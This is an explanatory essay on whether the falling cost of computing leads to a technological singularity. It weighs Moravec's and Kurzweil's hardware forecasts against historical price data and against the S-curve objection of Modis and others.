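# Does cheaper computing lead to a technological singularity? The argument from falling costs and the objection from S-curves

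## The argument from cheaper computing to a singularity

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which machine-driven progress becomes too fast for people to predict or control. The word goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann. His colleague Stanislaw Ulam reported in 1958 that the two had discussed technology accelerating towards "some essential singularity" in human history, beyond which human affairs as people knew them could not continue.

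One argument for a technological singularity starts from the falling price of computers. Computing has been getting cheaper for about a century, and very quickly since the Second World War. Proponents argue that if this continues, machines with the raw power of a human brain will cost next to nothing, intelligent machines will follow, and those machines will design better ones at an increasing pace. Critics usually answer that the growth of a technology speeds up, then slows down and levels off. They often cite flight after the moon landing as an example.

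### Doubling times and Moore's law

The dispute is about the price-performance of computing, meaning how much computation a fixed sum of money buys. People often confuse this with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Moore's law concerns density, and neither cost nor speed follows directly from it. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, distinguishes the two and prefers to track speed per unit of cost, because that measure also captures improvements in computer design. Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, uses the name more loosely in *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a 2018 post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, where "Moore's Law" means that the speed and capacity of computers double every 18 months.

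Growth is exponential when a quantity rises by a constant percentage per unit of time. Its doubling time T is then also constant, and over a period t it grows by a factor of 2^(t/T). If the amount of computing that a fixed sum buys doubles every two years, it grows by about 41% a year. After twenty years it has doubled ten times, so the same money buys 2^10 = 1,024 times as much computing. With Felten's 18 months, the factor over twenty years is about ten thousand. A small difference in doubling time therefore makes a large difference within a generation, so it matters which version of "Moore's law" a forecaster uses.

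### From Good to Kurzweil

Nobody put forward the whole argument at once, and its last step is the oldest. The British mathematician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". Vinge (1993) quotes the key passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. The price of computers plays no part in his reasoning. He thought that to build one, people needed to better understand the human brain, human thought, or both.

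Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, introduced the link to price in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that he estimated the computing power of a brain and plotted the historical fall in the cost of computing to project when computers would match it. He concluded that a $10,000 computer would reach his estimate for the brain, ten trillion operations per second, by about 2020 or 2030.

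A decade later, Moravec again estimated the brain's computing power in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 trillion instructions per second for the whole brain. Moravec judged that humanlike machines would make economic sense once a computer that powerful cost about $1,000, which he expected in the 2020s based on the trend at the time.

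This date is for hardware. To get from hardware to intelligence, Moravec relied on a separate claim, that AI programs improve about as fast as the computers available to researchers. He blamed the field's poor record between 1960 and 1990 on its computers, which stayed at around a million instructions per second throughout.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, combined Moravec's trend with Good's intelligence explosion. He named four ways that greater-than-human intelligence might arise: computers that "wake up", large networks that do the same, very close links between people and computers, and improvements to human biology. The first three depend heavily on better hardware, and Vinge based his forecast "largely" on the hardware trend. He wrote that he would be surprised if such intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He also described what would happen if the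 forecast failed. If single neurons compute far more than most people assume, the machines of 1992 might have fallen short of the brain by a factor of up to ten billion. In that case, hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the most general claim. He treated the growth of computing as one instance of a "law of accelerating returns", under which each stage of a technology supplies the tools for building the next. He estimated that the brain performs 20 million billion calculations per second, and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power around 2023 and the equivalent of ten billion brains by around 2049. His 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* predicted human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045, the two dates most people associate with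 him. *The Singularity Is Nearer* reaffirmed both in 2024.

Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing capacity is 200 times Moravec's, but under exponential growth this difference moves the predicted date by relatively little. A factor of 200 is fewer than eight doublings, which take about 15 years if price-performance doubles every two years and under eight years if it doubles every year. Kurzweil likewise argues that errors of several orders of magnitude shift his dates by relatively few years. This holds only while the exponential growth continues. If costs stop falling, an error of a factor of 200 could mean that computers never reach the brain's capacity.

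### Three meanings of "singularity"

These writers use "singularity" in different senses. Sandberg's 2010 survey, *An overview of models of technological singularity*, lists nine meanings and sorts most of the literature into three main groups. Good, Vinge and Kurzweil each belong to a different group.

Good's central idea is a loop in which machines improve the design of machines. He called it an intelligence explosion, and others later classed it as a "singularity". Vinge uses the term to mean a limit on prediction, the point at which "our models must be discarded" because something cleverer than people is driving events. Kurzweil uses it to mean a period of very steep but smooth growth. He describes this as the "nearly vertical phase" of an exponential, and adds that growth rates stay finite and the mathematics does not break down.

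The writer Kevin Kelly objected that an exponential has no special point on it, and Kurzweil largely agreed. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) accepts that the singularity "is not a discrete event" and calls discussions of infinity beside the point. He compares the singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, past which it is hard to see. He illustrates the smoothness of the curve with the early internet. Growth from 10,000 to 80,000 computers interested a few thousand scientists, while growth from 10 million to 80 million a decade later changed the world, although the two stretches of the curve look identical.

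One of these meanings can apply without the others. Machines might improve one another at a rate that people could follow, or the future might become unpredictable without any such improvement. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued in 2007 that the meanings even conflict, because Kurzweil extrapolates present trends past the arrival of superhuman intelligence, while Vinge holds that extrapolation must fail at that point and Good expects a sudden upswing there.

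The definition of the singularity matters more now that several leaders of AI companies say it has begun. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that "we are now in the singularity". Elon Musk made the same claim that month, and in October Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund that it had begun in 2026. Altman described a transition that forms part of "one crazy exponential", with no single decisive tipping point. This is the singularity in Kurzweil's sense, so someone can believe Altman and still doubt that Good's loop will run away. All three men also have a stake in companies that build the technology, so their statements are weak evidence about the singularity in either sense.

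### Why an exponential never becomes vertical

On an ordinary graph, exponential growth looks nearly flat for a long time and then seems to shoot upwards. The bend comes from the choice of scale. On a logarithmic axis, where each equal step up multiplies the value by the same factor, the same numbers form a straight line. The quantity is finite at every date, and its percentage growth rate stays constant.

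Felten built his Princeton CITP post on this fact. For the rate of improvement to become literally infinite, machine intelligence would have to grow faster than any exponential, with a doubling time that shrinks all the way to zero, and he knew of no theoretical reason to expect that. The equation that Sandberg discusses shows where the border lies. Let X be the stock of knowledge or technology, and let it grow at the rate

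X′ = g·X^φ

where g is a positive constant and the exponent φ measures how strongly existing knowledge helps to produce more. If φ equals 1, growth is exponential and the doubling time stays constant. If φ is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. Only if φ is above 1 do the doublings come faster and faster, so that X goes to infinity at a definite date. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity.

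Kurzweil's curve is steeper than a plain exponential, since he holds that the growth rate itself grows, but it never becomes vertical. Putting 2045 into the formula he fitted to twentieth-century machines gives about 2 × 10^24 calculations per second for $1,000, with a doubling time of about eight months, down from about fourteen in 2000. Nothing in the formula sets 2045 apart from 2044 or 2046, so the date has to come from a judgement about what so much computing would do.

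Felten also claimed that virtually nothing in nature or human affairs grows faster than exponentially over time, which seems too strong. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied in a comment under the Princeton CITP post that almost every measure of human output has done so over the long run. Population, for example, once grew at 0.001% a year, later at 0.01%, then at 0.1% and then at 1%. Christiano agreed that growth rates cannot rise forever, but he wanted to know whether the economy could reach growth of 10% or 100% a year before it hits its limits, since most people would call that a singularity even if growth never became infinite.

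So the mathematical point does not refute predictions of very fast growth, though Sandberg complains that people have used it to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical. It does show that falling costs alone are not enough to produce a singularity. In a second Princeton CITP post, Felten estimates that computers improved roughly ten-billion-fold over about fifty years, and says the effect on society was large but gradual. A steady fall in price buys more computing for the same money, but it leads to a singularity only if that computing produces intelligence and the intelligence speeds up progress.

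### The four premises

Nordmann (2008), in *Singular Simplicity*, a critical essay for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, sums up the inference in a sentence: work the idea of exponential technological growth through to its logical conclusion, and the singularity is what you get. That is how the popular version often sounds, but it is unfair to the better ones. Kurzweil calls hardware with the capacity of a brain "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for human levels of ability. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

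1. The cost of computing has fallen exponentially for a long time.
2. It will go on falling for long enough to make very large amounts of computing cheap.
3. Cheap enough computing yields intelligence beyond the human.
4. Such intelligence speeds its own improvement enough to run away before anything stops it.

Few people deny that costs have fallen exponentially, and Felten accepts it, but they disagree about the pace and which measure to trust. The other three premises all have determined opponents. *Summary: Against the singularity hypothesis*, a digest of a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, gives the usual reason for doubting that the fall will last, which is that physical and financial constraints become harder to overcome. It also reports that exponentially better hardware has brought only linear gains in tasks such as chess and protein folding, which counts against the step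 from cheap computing to superhuman intelligence. The AI researcher François Chollet disputes the runaway in *The Singularity is not coming*, arguing that a self-improving AI would soon stagnate without exponentially growing computing resources, and that even with them its progress might be only linear.

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI, observe that improvement in a given area of technology tends to accelerate at first and then level off, rather than continue into a singularity. Critics mostly direct this S-curve objection at the claim that costs will keep falling, but it applies equally to runaway growth in machine intelligence, which could also level off. Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve but replies that a new technology takes over when the old one levels off.

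Even without that reply, the S-curve objection defeats the argument for a singularity only if the price-performance of computing levels off at a low enough ceiling. If it levels off at a thousand times what superhuman intelligence requires, the argument is unaffected. Russell and Norvig's observation about the history of technology does not show how high the ceiling is.

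## What the record of computing costs shows

Economists and engineers have compiled figures to test the first premise, that the cost of computing has fallen exponentially for a long time. A calculator from 1900 and a modern laptop have almost no tasks in common, so anyone comparing their prices must first decide what counts as the same amount of computing.

### A price series that begins with clerks

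In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, the Yale economist William Nordhaus (2007) gathered prices and performance for 253 devices, from pencil-and-paper arithmetic to the personal computers of 2006. On his scale, a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies two in 80 seconds has a computing power of one. He measured adding machines by their speed of addition. For computers from the Second World War until about 1975, he used a formula that also includes memory and word length, the number of digits a machine handles at once. He measured later computers with suites of test programs, which by 2000 included chess and quantum physics. He then linked these measures into one index.

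Nordhaus also drew on a simpler formula of Moravec's, which works for almost any machine:

power = [6 + log₂(memory) + word length/2] / [(7 × addition time + multiplication time)/8]

The numerator is an estimate of how much information each operation handles. The denominator is the average time per operation in a mix of seven additions to one multiplication, which is about 16 seconds for Nordhaus's human calculator.

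Nordhaus calculated the cost of computing by assuming 10% interest and 10% depreciation a year on each machine and 2,000 hours of use a year, then adding running costs. On these assumptions, the capital cost of a $1,000 machine is about ten cents an hour.

Chaining several measures across a trillionfold range could let errors accumulate. To check for this, a colleague of Nordhaus timed a Dell computer on a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. Moravec's formula then put the computer at 470 billion times the power of a person, close to the chained index's figure of 410 billion. The early data are much weaker. Nordhaus found performance figures for 32 technologies from before 1940 but considered the price and performance data reasonably reliable for only 12.

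After inflation, the price of a unit of computing fell by a factor of about seven trillion between 1850 and 2006, with almost all of the decline coming after the early 1940s. The median machine of 1900–1939 computed at about a fifth of the cost of a clerk, and the most likely break in the trend, according to a statistical test, is 1944. The table gives Nordhaus's rates of decline and the implied doubling times for price-performance. The rates are logarithmic, so 69.3% a year means the price halves every year.

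| Period | Fall in real price per year | Doubling time of price-performance |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | no clear trend |
| 1945–1955 | 45.1% | 18 months |
| 1955–1965 | 42.5% | 20 months |
| 1965–1975 | 36.3% | 23 months |
| 1975–1985 | 21.6% | 39 months |
| 1985–1995 | 74.3% | 11 months |
| 1995–2006 | 60.8% | 14 months |

After 1945 the doubling time for computing power per dollar ranged from 11 to 39 months, so costs did not fall strictly exponentially. Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown of the 1960s and 1970s. Still, he found that costs fell very fast for six decades and did not stop falling in any of them.

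Moravec (1998), in *ROBOT*, plotted 150 computers from 1900 to 1997 and found a similar shape after the war. The computing power that $1,000 bought rose about a thousandfold every 20 years between 1940 and 1980, and then about a thousandfold in ten years. The two series differ for the years before the war. Moravec puts machines at a thousand times human speed by 1940, whereas Nordhaus puts the best pre-war machines at only ten to 100 times. This affects Kurzweil's claim of "double" exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself rises exponentially. If Nordhaus is right, much of the apparent acceleration over the twentieth century is a single jump in the 1940s, when electronics replaced mechanical parts.

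Moravec's trend also held up after his data ended. Katja Grace (2015), of the research group AI Impacts, found that a billion operations per second cost about $3 in 2015, compared with roughly $1 on his extrapolated line. A threefold error is small for an 18-year forecast that predicted an improvement of more than a hundred thousandfold.

### Tuomi's objection and Kurzweil's reply

In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), Ilkka Tuomi denied that the record was exponential at all. He argued that Moore's law had never accurately described the industry, and that people had stretched it from component counts to speed and then to prices. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, wrote in 1965 that the number of components on the cheapest-to-make chips was doubling every year. In 1975 he predicted a doubling every two years for the most complex chips. Most people quote a figure of 18 months,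 which Moore denied ever having given.

Tuomi then checked each version of the law. The number of transistors on Intel's processors doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, then every 33 months, and then every 54 months in the early Pentium generations. The number jumped when Intel moved memory onto the same chip. He also noted that it is easy to draw a straight line by choosing which dates to use. A 16-kilobit memory chip, for example, can be dated to 1976, when it became available, or to 1983, when shipments peaked.

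His evidence on transistors is weaker than it sounds. His own endpoints, 2,250 transistors in 1971 and 42 million in 2000, give an average doubling time of about 24 months, which matches Moore's revised rate. Growth was irregular, but the two-year rule fit the three decades well overall. Doubling every 18 months would have put about 1.5 billion transistors on a chip by 2000, far more than the actual number.

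Tuomi took his price data from studies that adjust personal computer prices for improvements in quality. One of them found that desktop prices fell 18% a year from 1976 to 1989, 34% a year from 1989 to 1994, and 41% a year from 1994 to 1999. Tuomi converted these rates into halving times of about 50, 28 and 24 months and concluded that the cost of computing had never halved every 18 months. But he applied the formula for growth to a rate of decline. A price that falls 41% a year is multiplied by 0.59 each year, so it halves in ln 0.5 / ln 0.59 ≈ 1.3 years, or 16 months. The other two figures should be about 42 and 20 months.

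With the correct formula, prices in the late 1990s halved in less than the 18 months given by the rule that Tuomi rejected. He was still right that no constant rate fits, because the halving time dropped from 42 months to 16. The economists he relied on disagreed widely, and another estimate he cited for 1995–2000 was a fall of only 17% a year, which would mean a halving time of nearly four years.

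Kurzweil replied by comparing two computers he had used. One, at MIT in 1967, ran a quarter of a million instructions per second and cost several million dollars. The other, which he had recently bought for $2,000, ran a billion per second. Kurzweil wrote that if Tuomi were correct, he would have to conclude that these machines "never really existed". Taking "several million" as three million, the second computer gave about six million times as much computing per dollar. Over about 36 years, that is a doubling roughly every 19 months. The comparison is good evidence that the price of computing fell enormously, but two data points are not enough to tell whether it fell at a constant rate, which is what Tuomi disputed.

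In *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber trace the quarrel between Tuomi and Kurzweil to the word "exponential", which Tuomi used strictly and Kurzweil very loosely. Kurzweil also accused Tuomi of believing that progress was linear, which Tuomi had never claimed.

Nordhaus and Tuomi also measured the prices of different things. During roughly the 1990s and early 2000s, the price of computers and peripherals fell about 18% a year by official US figures, while the price of computing power fell about 58% a year by Nordhaus's. The price of a computer also covers its case, ports and assembly, which get cheaper more slowly than the processor. In late 2005, the processor accounted for $218 of the $809 cost of a Dell machine. The price of computation is more relevant to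 an argument about machine intelligence, so Tuomi's evidence on PC prices weakens the first premise only to a limited extent.

### One name for several quantities

"The cost of computing" can mean several quantities, each with its own history. Mollick (2006) notes that Moore's law, which describes the growth in the number of transistors per chip, is known as a self-fulfilling prophecy because companies set their production goals by it. Tuomi disagrees and attributes the trend to the unusual economic conditions in which the chip industry developed. If companies' goals sustain the trend, it could end when they decide the next step costs too much.

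Putting more transistors on a chip doesn't necessarily lower the cost per transistor, because a chip with twice as many may also cost twice as much to make. Moore's 1965 article was largely about the cost per component. He estimated that this cost was lowest with about ten components per chip in 1962 and 50 in 1965, and expected it to fall to a tenth of its 1965 level within five years.

Kurzweil has written that "every aspect" of information technology is growing exponentially. Muehlhauser and Rieber checked several aspects and found that the claim is false if taken literally, as many of his readers take it. Computations per dollar were still improving exponentially when they wrote. They could not find the sources behind Kurzweil's chart, or tell whether he had adjusted it for inflation, so they rebuilt the series from other data and reached the same result. But clock speeds had stopped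 rising exponentially in 2004. Growth in the capacity of DRAM, a computer's main working memory, had also slowed. Capacity had quadrupled every three years for two decades, but it doubled only once between 2006 and 2010. Hard drives had been getting exponentially cheaper for about 30 years when floods in Thailand destroyed several factories in 2011. Prices rose for a while and then stayed fairly flat.

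In recent AI hardware, energy efficiency, measured in operations per joule, has improved at about the same pace as price-performance. Robi Rahman's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, a data note for the research institute Epoch AI, finds that the efficiency of leading AI chips has doubled about every two years. Efficiency matters more as data centres grow, because cheap chips are of little use to an owner who cannot power them.

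### The current pace for AI chips

The long series end before the current AI boom. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended the record to new types of chip and to cloud computing. They found that the cost of computation was still falling rapidly, though more slowly than before the mid-2010s.

Estimates of the pace for AI chips depend on the method. *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (Rahman 2024) reports a doubling in about 32 months. A later analysis by Epoch AI covers 24 kinds of chip sold between 2023 and 2025, weighted by buyers' spending on each. It found that performance per dollar grew about 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. That is a doubling every 1.7 years, slower than in the last two decades of Nordhaus's data but close to his rates for 1955–1975.

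The improvement was uneven. Performance per dollar grew only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Blackwell, the newest generation of chips from Nvidia, the largest supplier. A forecast based on either period alone would have been misleading. The rate is steadier over a longer period. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 but has roughly 200 times the performance, so it gives 37 times as much performance per dollar, which is again about 49% a year over nine years.

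These figures depend on how Epoch AI measures performance and price. It uses theoretical peak performance, which real workloads seldom reach, and counts only the price of the accelerator card or module. In another comparison, it adds an eighth of the cost of an eight-chip server to each chip. It also prices Google's chips at roughly what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while Nvidia's prices include a large profit margin. One of Google's chips therefore looks about two and a half times as cost-effective as the average chip sold at the end of 2025. Part of what most buyers pay is profit for the seller, so more competition could lower prices without any technical progress.

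These are purchase prices, but many AI developers rent their chips by the hour, and rents depend on scarcity as well as hardware quality. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identify advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory as the bottlenecks on AI chip production in 2025. When such bottlenecks limit supply, the rent for an existing chip can rise even while new chips offer more computing per dollar.

### Cheaper computing and larger budgets

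The amount of computing that goes into AI has grown much faster than its price has fallen, because developers are also spending more. Kurzweil's own mathematics separates the two effects. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his 2005 book, assumes that the speed of computing V is proportional to the world's knowledge W, so V = c₁W. Knowledge grows in proportion to V times N, the resources that people devote to computing, and N itself grows exponentially at a rate c₄. Together these assumptions give

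dW/dt = c₁c₂c₃ · e^(c₄t) · W

where the other constants only set the scale. The growth rate of W is therefore c₁c₂c₃ · e^(c₄t), which rises exponentially at exactly the rate at which resources grow. If N stays constant, the extra factor disappears and knowledge grows as a plain exponential. The second level of exponential growth, which Kurzweil presents as a feature of technology, comes entirely from rising budgets in this model.

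Suppose that the compute used to train an AI model, measured as the total number of arithmetic operations, grows fivefold a year while price-performance grows 1.4-fold. The remaining factor of 5/1.4 ≈ 3.6 must come mostly from larger budgets and longer training runs, which also cost more because they occupy the chips for more hours. Because the factors multiply, we compare their contributions using logarithms. Cheaper hardware accounts for ln 1.4 / ln 5 ≈ 0.34/1.61 ≈ 0.21, or about a fifth, of the growth.

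Both numbers in the example are realistic. The investment firm BOND, in a chart of Epoch AI's May 2025 data, puts the growth in training compute for notable AI models at 360% a year, a factor of 4.6. The two estimates for chips give annual factors of 1.3 and 1.49. With these inputs, cheaper hardware accounts for between 17% and 26% of the growth in training compute.

Epoch AI's data on chip sales support a similar conclusion for the market as a whole. The annual spending they list rose about fivefold in constant dollars, from about $39 billion in 2023 to about $196 billion in 2025. Over the same two years, average performance per dollar rose by a factor of about 2.3. Buyers therefore acquired nearly twelve times as much computing power in 2025 as in 2023, and falling prices account for about a third of that increase on a log scale.

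This weakens any argument for a singularity that extrapolates from the recent growth of AI, because falling costs alone would not sustain that pace. If budgets and run lengths stopped growing while price-performance kept improving 1.4-fold a year, training compute would double about every two years instead of every five months. Most of the recent growth depends on companies continuing to multiply their spending, which they can do only while investors or customers supply the money.

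### The price of a fixed ability

Some people measure progress by the price of using AI instead of the price of chips. Companies usually charge for their models by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. Token prices have fallen steeply. But a token from one model may be worth far more than a token from another, so the average price is a poor measure of progress unless it accounts for quality.

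In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues therefore hold quality fixed by measuring the cost of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. They use price and benchmark data from Epoch AI and the company Artificial Analysis. For frontier models, this cost fell by a factor of about five to ten a year. Even a fivefold annual fall is much faster than any rate in Nordhaus's table.

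Cheaper hardware can explain only a small part of this fall in price. If chips give 1.3 to 1.5 times as much computing per dollar each year, they account for between about a tenth and a quarter of the fall on a log scale. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the decline to economic forces, better hardware and more efficient algorithms. The economic forces include competition, which can reduce sellers' profit margins only until they reach zero. Benchmarks are also imperfect measures of ability. If developers tune small, cheap models to well-known tests, the price of a given score will fall faster than the price of the skill it is supposed to measure.

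According to the same study, however, much of the recent progress on advanced benchmarks came from models that cost more to run. Many newer models work through a problem at length before they answer, so they use more tokens per task. If the price per token falls tenfold while a model uses twenty times as many tokens, the task costs twice as much. A user who always wants the best available answer may therefore pay more, even though last year's level of performance now costs a fraction of what it did.

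## S-curves and the claim that one follows another

People who doubt the second premise, that the cost of computing will keep falling for long enough, usually expect price-performance to follow an S-curve. Kurzweil expects S-curves too, but he thinks a new one begins whenever an old one flattens.

### The logistic curve

The simplest S-curve is the logistic curve:

X(t) = M / (1 + exp(−a(t − t₀)))

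X is the quantity that grows, such as the number of rabbits in a fenced field, and t is time. M is the ceiling, the number of rabbits the field can feed. The constant a determines how steeply the curve rises. The inflection point is t₀, when X reaches half of M and growth stops speeding up. Long after t₀, the exponential term in the denominator approaches zero and X approaches M. Long before t₀, that term is far larger than 1, so the formula reduces to X ≈ M·exp(a(t − t₀)), a plain exponential.

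The curve follows from one assumption, that growth is proportional both to the level already reached and to the room that remains:

dX/dt = a · X · (1 − X/M)

A few rabbits have few young, so the population grows slowly at first. Growth slows again when the field is nearly full, because most of the young starve. The population adds the most rabbits per month at the inflection point, when it is half the size the field can support. An epidemic grows the same way, because each patient can infect only people who have not yet caught the disease. So do the sales of a product that owners recommend to their friends. The percentage growth rate falls from the start. It equals a(1 − X/M), where a is the initial rate, X is the current size and M is the maximum, so by the inflection point it has dropped to half of a.

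In *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023) reviewed 25 studies that extrapolate technological trends and found that growth curves remain popular. They also note that a forecast's success depends on choosing a suitable curve.

### Why the bend shows late

An S-curve and an exponential look alike at first, and the logistic equation gives the size of the gap between them. Let p = X/M be the share of the ceiling that growth has reached. Rearranging the equation gives exp(a(t − t₀)) = p/(1 − p). At that moment the S-curve stands at M·p, while the exponential it started out on stands at M·p/(1 − p). The exponential is higher by a factor of 1/(1 − p), so its excess over the S-curve is

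1/(1 − p) − 1 = p/(1 − p)

The table gives this excess for several values of p. The last column assumes a quantity that doubles every two years at the start.

| Share of ceiling reached | Excess of the exponential | Growth up to the ceiling | Time to inflection point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 100-fold | 13 years |
| 5% | 5% | 20-fold | 8.5 years |
| 10% | 11% | 10-fold | 6.3 years |
| 13% | 15% | 7.7-fold | 5.5 years |
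| 25% | 33% | 4-fold | 3.2 years |
| 50% | 100% | 2-fold | none |

Records of computing costs are too uneven for a gap of 15% to stand out. Nordhaus's two ratings of a single Dell computer differed by about 15%, and Moravec's extrapolated trend was off by a factor of three in 2015. A logistic curve doesn't fall a factor of three below its exponential until it reaches two-thirds of its ceiling. A technology can therefore pass its inflection point before the slowdown shows in a few new figures.

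### Estimating the ceiling from early data

Early data also contain very little information about the height of the ceiling. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, explain why by writing growth as

dX/dt = k · H(X) · X

where k is the early growth rate and H is a braking term that starts at 1 and falls to zero at the ceiling. In the logistic curve, H = 1 − X/M. As long as X is small, H stays close to 1, so the data determine k well but give hardly any clue to the level at which H will reach zero.

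Sometimes early data cannot reveal the ceiling at all. Suppose that growth does not begin to slow until X reaches half its ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues draw four such curves, with ceilings of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5, and the four coincide exactly until the lowest begins to bend. No amount of perfectly accurate data from before that point could distinguish them. By contrast, three exact points completely determine a true logistic curve, but this helps only a forecaster who already knows that the growth is logistic and whose data contain no errors.

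The same researchers ran 500 simulations in which they estimated the ceiling of a logistic curve from five noisy readings taken before its inflection point. On average the estimate was 12% too low, or 4% too high when they supplied the true growth rate. Single estimates can be much further off. The test also makes the method look more accurate than it is, because the researchers started by assuming a ceiling between zero and twice the true value, a range centered on the right answer. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) describes the same difficulty in models of population growth, where data from the early and middle stages leave an extremely wide range of possible ceilings.

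According to *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, fitting also biases a logistic curve toward flattening as early and as low as the procedure allows, and larger errors in the data make this worse. Sandberg and colleagues found that the estimated inflection point tends to land close to the present and the estimated ceiling close to twice the current level. These estimates go together because a logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. The researchers advise treating a ceiling estimated before the inflection point as a minimum, unless there is reason to think that whatever limits growth acts strongly from the start.

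A current example comes from AI. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures their time horizon, which is the length of task, judged by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes in half of its attempts. Its plot shows time horizons growing exponentially. In February 2026, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* fitted S-curves instead. It placed one inflection point just after September 2024, when OpenAI released its first "reasoning" model, and another in the near future, followed by a plateau. Its curve fitted past results better than METR's exponential but, as the paper concedes, it also had more parameters. An exponential is a logistic curve with an infinitely high ceiling, so the best logistic curve never fits worse than the best exponential on the same measure of error.

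*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), which criticises METR's measure, notes that the plot still showed exponential growth when METR added its last model in May 2026. Three more months of growth cannot refute the February paper's forecast of a plateau. But both of that paper's inflection points lie close to the date of the fit, and curve fitting tends to put them there whether or not a plateau is near.

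### Modis's argument against the singularity

Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecasting consultant, used the S-curve to argue mathematically against the singularity. Kurzweil's 2005 book drew on data that Modis had collected about milestones in the history of the universe. In *The Singularity Myth* (2005), Modis said the book lacked scientific rigour, and he criticised it again in a journal in 2006. He set out the mathematics in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012).

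He first claims that every exponential in natural growth is the early part of an S-curve. Growth always levels off, because rabbits run out of grass and products run out of buyers. He then argues that Kurzweil's "knee", the point where an exponential seems to shoot upwards, is an effect of the graph's scale.

Modis then redefines the knee as the time when growth that still looks exponential begins to have very serious effects on society. He argues that this must happen when growth has reached between 10% and 13% of its ceiling, because below 10% it is too slight to matter much, and above 13% the curve would differ from an exponential by more than 15% and people would notice. He compares growth below 10% to a seedling less than a tenth of its tree's final height, which a rabbit can still eat.

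A trend at 13% of its ceiling can still grow by a factor of about 7, and one at 10% by a factor of 10. Modis compares these figures with historical cases. He suggests that American oil production reached its knee in the early 1930s, since by then cars had replaced almost all horses. Cumulative production was then about 7% of its eventual ceiling, which left a factor of 14. For transistor counts, he relies on Gordon Moore's expectation of three more generations. Even if each generation doubled the count, the total increase would be only a factor of 2³ = 8. He concludes that any trend now approaching its knee has at most about 14-fold growth left, which is too little for a singularity.

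### How much growth can remain

The 13% figure supports a different conclusion, that the absence of a bend sets a minimum for the remaining growth but no maximum. A trend that shows no bend has probably reached less than 13% of its ceiling, so at least sevenfold growth remains ("at least" is Modis's own wording). The trend could equally be at 1% of its ceiling, with 100-fold growth to come, or at a billionth.

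Modis's 14-fold limit rests entirely on the assumption that nothing below about 10% of its ceiling matters much to society. But the effect of computers on society depends on what people can do with them now, not on how far they will eventually improve. Similarly, a rabbit can eat a half-metre seedling whether it would grow to 5 metres or 50. Modis's own oil example falls below 10%. Computing has also exceeded his limit, since the performance per dollar of Nvidia's chips rose 37-fold in the nine years after 2016.

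Modis's work on the accuracy of such fits is also evidence against a firm maximum. He and a colleague found by simulation that when the data cover 23% of an S-curve, the ceiling is uncertain by up to ±75% at 90% confidence. The remaining growth could then be anything from a factor of 0.25/0.23 ≈ 1.1 to 1.75/0.23 ≈ 7.6. The estimate becomes precise only late in the curve, when it is of little use. *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics* (2024) gives an uncertainty of ±2.8% for American oil extracted by traditional methods, but the data in that case cover 85% of the curve. Sandberg and colleagues report that Modis has advised forecasters to make several fits and keep the one with the highest ceiling.

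The S-curve fitted to world population depends heavily on the choice of data. Modis fits one curve to the years 1900 to 2009, and it is already slowing towards its ceiling. He fits another to the past 2,000 years, and it rises to 1,750 billion people by 2700. He calls forecasts for such a distant date more appropriate to fiction than to science, but he used the same method for both curves.

His opening claim also goes beyond the common view that no exponential lasts forever, because an exponential can end without reaching a ceiling. *A General Description of Growth Trends* (2022) points out that growth can slow without a fixed limit, and that even limited growth does not always follow a logistic curve. With φ = 0.5 in the equation X′ = g·X^φ, for example, X eventually grows as the square of time, so it passes every level. This kind of slowdown would delay cheap computing but not rule it out.

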